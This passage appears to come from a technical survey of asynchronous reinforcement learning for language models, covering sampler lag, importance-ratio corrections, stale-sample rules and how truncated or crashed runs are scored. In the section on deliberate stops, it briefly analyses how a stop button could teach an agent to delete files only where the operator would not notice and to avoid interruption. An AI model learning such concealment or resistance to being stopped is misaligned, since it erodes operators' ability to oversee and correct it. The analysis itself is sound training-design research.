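| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Either correction was enough to compensate for the numerical difference, but neither fully compensated for the lag. On a larger model, truncated ratios began to fail at step 11, when a few samples with large ratios dominated the average. These were short runs on small models, and a sampler that never updates its weights is an extreme case.

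### From generation to update in AReaL

Systems let the sampler lag to save time. Responses vary greatly in length, and a synchronous system must wait for the longest one in each batch before updating the model. An asynchronous system generates and trains at the same time on separate processors. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system.

In AReaL, the sampler starts a response with its current weights. If new weights arrive before the response is complete, the sampler pauses, loads them and continues from the same token, so different parts of one response can come from different versions of the model. The finished response waits until there is a full batch, and the trainer uses it only once. Fu and colleagues limit the lag to 4 training steps for coding and 8 for mathematics. Each training step contains several updates on small groups of samples, so the lag is larger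 when counted in updates.

The trainer then applies a modified version of PPO's clipped objective:

$$L = \hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\min\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}\hat A,\ \text{clip}\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{prox}}},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon\Big)\hat A\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ is the token's probability when the sampler generated it, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is the trainer's probability just before the current training step, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the probability during that step. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.5, and the trainer has since raised it to 0.65. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, ordinary PPO would clip at 0.6, so a token with a positive advantage would add nothing to the update. The modified objective gives the token a weight of 1.3 and lets its probability range from 0.52 to 0.78 before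 clipping, so the trainer can still learn from it (own calculation).

Fu and colleagues tested both objectives on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives its scores on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model scored 29.3 before training.

| Maximum lag (training steps) | Ordinary PPO | Modified objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
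| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the modified objective, a lag of up to 8 steps lowered the score by at most a point. Ordinary PPO scored lower at a lag of 4 than at 8 or 16, so chance probably has a large effect on single results. AReaL finished training in 14.8 hours, compared with 41.0 for its synchronous version. For a 32-billion-parameter coding model, asynchronous training took 31.1 hours instead of 51.1, and the model scored 61.0 instead of 61.2.

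### Discarding old samples

*GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a language model for coding and other agent tasks, describes a stricter approach. For every response, the system logs the exact tokens, their probabilities at generation time and the versions of the weights that produced them. The trainer discards the whole response if the oldest of those versions is too far behind the current one. It also computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its logged probability, and ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range. PPO's clip would still let a token affect the update if its ratio had left the range in the direction that worsens the objective, but this rule removes tokens on both sides.

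*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same rule for ratios but discards less data. If the first 3,000 tokens of a 10,000-token response are too old, GLM-5's trainer drops the whole response. Solar's trainer ignores only the old tokens and trains on the other 7,000, provided that 70% is a large enough share of the response.

These rules affect which responses the model learns from. Long responses take longer to write and are therefore older, so an age limit tends to exclude them. *DORA* (2026), which studied another asynchronous system, found that responses one version old were correct 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones, and were 47% longer at the median. Among problems of similar difficulty, the accuracy gap was less than 0.6 percentage points. To reduce the bias toward short responses, Solar's trainer sorts the waiting responses by length and draws each batch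 from the whole range.

### When lag makes training collapse

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models without correcting for lag, varying the learning rate and the number of updates between synchronisations. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to that number, so it would be about a quarter as high when synchronising every 16 updates as when synchronising every 4. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse, so a run that improves for a long time may still be unstable.

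*Beyond Precision* reports that truncating or masking importance ratios sometimes only postpones a collapse. *GAC* (2026) instead corrects the direction of the updates, because successive updates on old data tend to reinforce one another. At a lag of 16, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. Other corrections scored 4 to 5 points lower.

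### Responses that hit a limit

Most interruptions in this kind of training come from limits on length or time. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, for example, limits a coding agent to 200 turns and 3,600 seconds. Pardo and colleagues handle time limits by bootstrapping from the last state, which requires an estimate of the unfinished response's value. GRPO uses the group average instead of a value network, so it has no such estimate. Programs therefore usually score a cut-off response as a failure, drop it, or mask it, which means keeping its reward in the group average but leaving its tokens out of the update.

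Suppose the model can solve a problem by a short method, which is right 60% of the time, or a long one, which is right 80% of the time if it can finish. The limit cuts off half of the long responses, whether or not they would have been right. In a group of 20 responses, 10 use each method. The short method gives 6 correct answers, and the long method gives 4 correct answers, 1 wrong one and 5 cut-off responses. The table omits division by the standard deviation (own calculations). Its last column gives the policy gradient with respect to the log-odds of choosing the long method, summed over the group.

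| Treatment of cut-off responses | Group average | Average advantage, short | Average advantage, finished long | Push towards the long method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as failures | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.30 | −1.00 |
| Drop before averaging | 0.67 | −0.07 | +0.13 | +0.67 |
| Mask after averaging | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.25 |

If the program scores cut-off responses as failures, the model learns to use the short method instead of the long one once the limit cuts off more than 25% of long responses. This is the right choice if the same limit will apply when people use the model, but not if the limit exists only to save computing time during training.

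If the program drops the cut-off responses, training favors the long method no matter how often the limit cuts responses off. Masking gives a result in between. With an even mix of methods, it starts to favor the short method once the limit cuts off more than about 59% of long responses. Masked responses are neither penalized nor reinforced, while the low group average gives short responses a positive advantage on average.

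Experiments support the first result. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off roughly 40% of responses at the start of training, and these usually received a reward of 0. The early gains came from fewer cut-offs, and the accuracy of completed responses began to rise only after about 100 steps. *DAPO* (2025) argues that giving cut-off responses a reward of 0 can penalize sound reasoning merely for its length. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) penalizes length deliberately, giving a reward of 0 to every response over a set length to teach the model to be brief.

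Dropping responses is safe only if the limit cuts off right and wrong answers equally often. Otherwise it causes the same error as deleting the interrupted runs in the fork example. If wrong attempts at the long method tend to repeat themselves until they reach the limit, most of the remaining long responses are correct, and the method looks better than it is. Li and colleagues therefore recommend choosing batches in a way that doesn't depend on the outcome.

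Masking has the same problem. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that when every cut-off response was masked, the model's responses grew towards the limit, and performance rose quickly and then fell. Masking only some of them, for example by leaving repetitive responses in the update, was more stable and gave better final results. kalomaze's blog post *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* adds that the bias depends on the dataset and on the current length of the model's responses, in ways that are hard to predict. Masking is often optional. For example, Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists a setting that leaves cut-off responses out of the update, but it is off by default.

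### Crashes and deliberate stops

Agents that run code can also fail because the test environment crashes. The systems behind GLM-5 and Solar Open 2 log the reason for each failure and exclude runs that ended in such a crash. If more than half of a group of runs remains, they duplicate valid runs to replace the excluded ones, and otherwise they drop the group. This prevents the model from learning to avoid tasks whose environments crash more often.

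A developer who adds a human stop button has to decide whether the training program treats a stop as a crash or as a failure. If it treats a stop as a crash, it drops the run, and the model learns nothing directly from it. This works if the operator stops runs at random, for example to free up a machine. But if the operator mostly stops agents that are about to delete important files, dropping those runs also removes the evidence against deleting files. If the program scores stopped runs as failures, the model learns to avoid whatever preceded the stop, which could be deleting the files or just deleting them where the operator would notice.

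### Why a short lag doesn't remove the lesson

A lagging sampler makes GRPO's data off-policy, but GRPO still doesn't ignore overrides as Q-learning does, because it uses the reward that each recorded response received. If a program gives a cut-off response a reward of 0, GRPO still uses that 0 when it trains on the response four updates later.

The importance ratio doesn't change this because it compares token probabilities, and a length limit isn't a token. In the example of the 20 responses scored as failures, suppose the trainer has since reduced the probability of the long method from 50% to 40%. Without a correction, the old responses push the model away from the long method with a strength of 1.00. With importance ratios, the strength is 0.96, the same as the average for 20 fresh responses (own calculation). The correction makes the old data match the current policy more closely, and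 so it preserves the effect of the length limit.

The outcome is similar if an operator inserts text into a response. GLM-5's trainer updates only on tokens the model generated, so the inserted text has no direct effect on the policy. But if the text leads to a wrong answer, the reward for the whole response falls, and the update makes all the model's own tokens in that response less likely.

Lag mainly delays the response to a change in supervision. If a developer removes the length limit, AReaL's trainer may keep receiving cut-off responses for up to 8 training steps. The limit on sample age can also change what the model learns. If it discards mostly long responses, the trainer may never receive those that would have hit the length limit. As lag increases, the model could then learn less strongly to avoid the length limit, for reasons unrelated to the update rule.

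The size of this effect is unknown. The studies of lag described here measure reward, accuracy and stability, not how sensitivity to interruption changes with lag. One could test this by training the same model at several synchronisation intervals with a fixed length limit, scoring cut-off responses as failures, and comparing how quickly their share falls.
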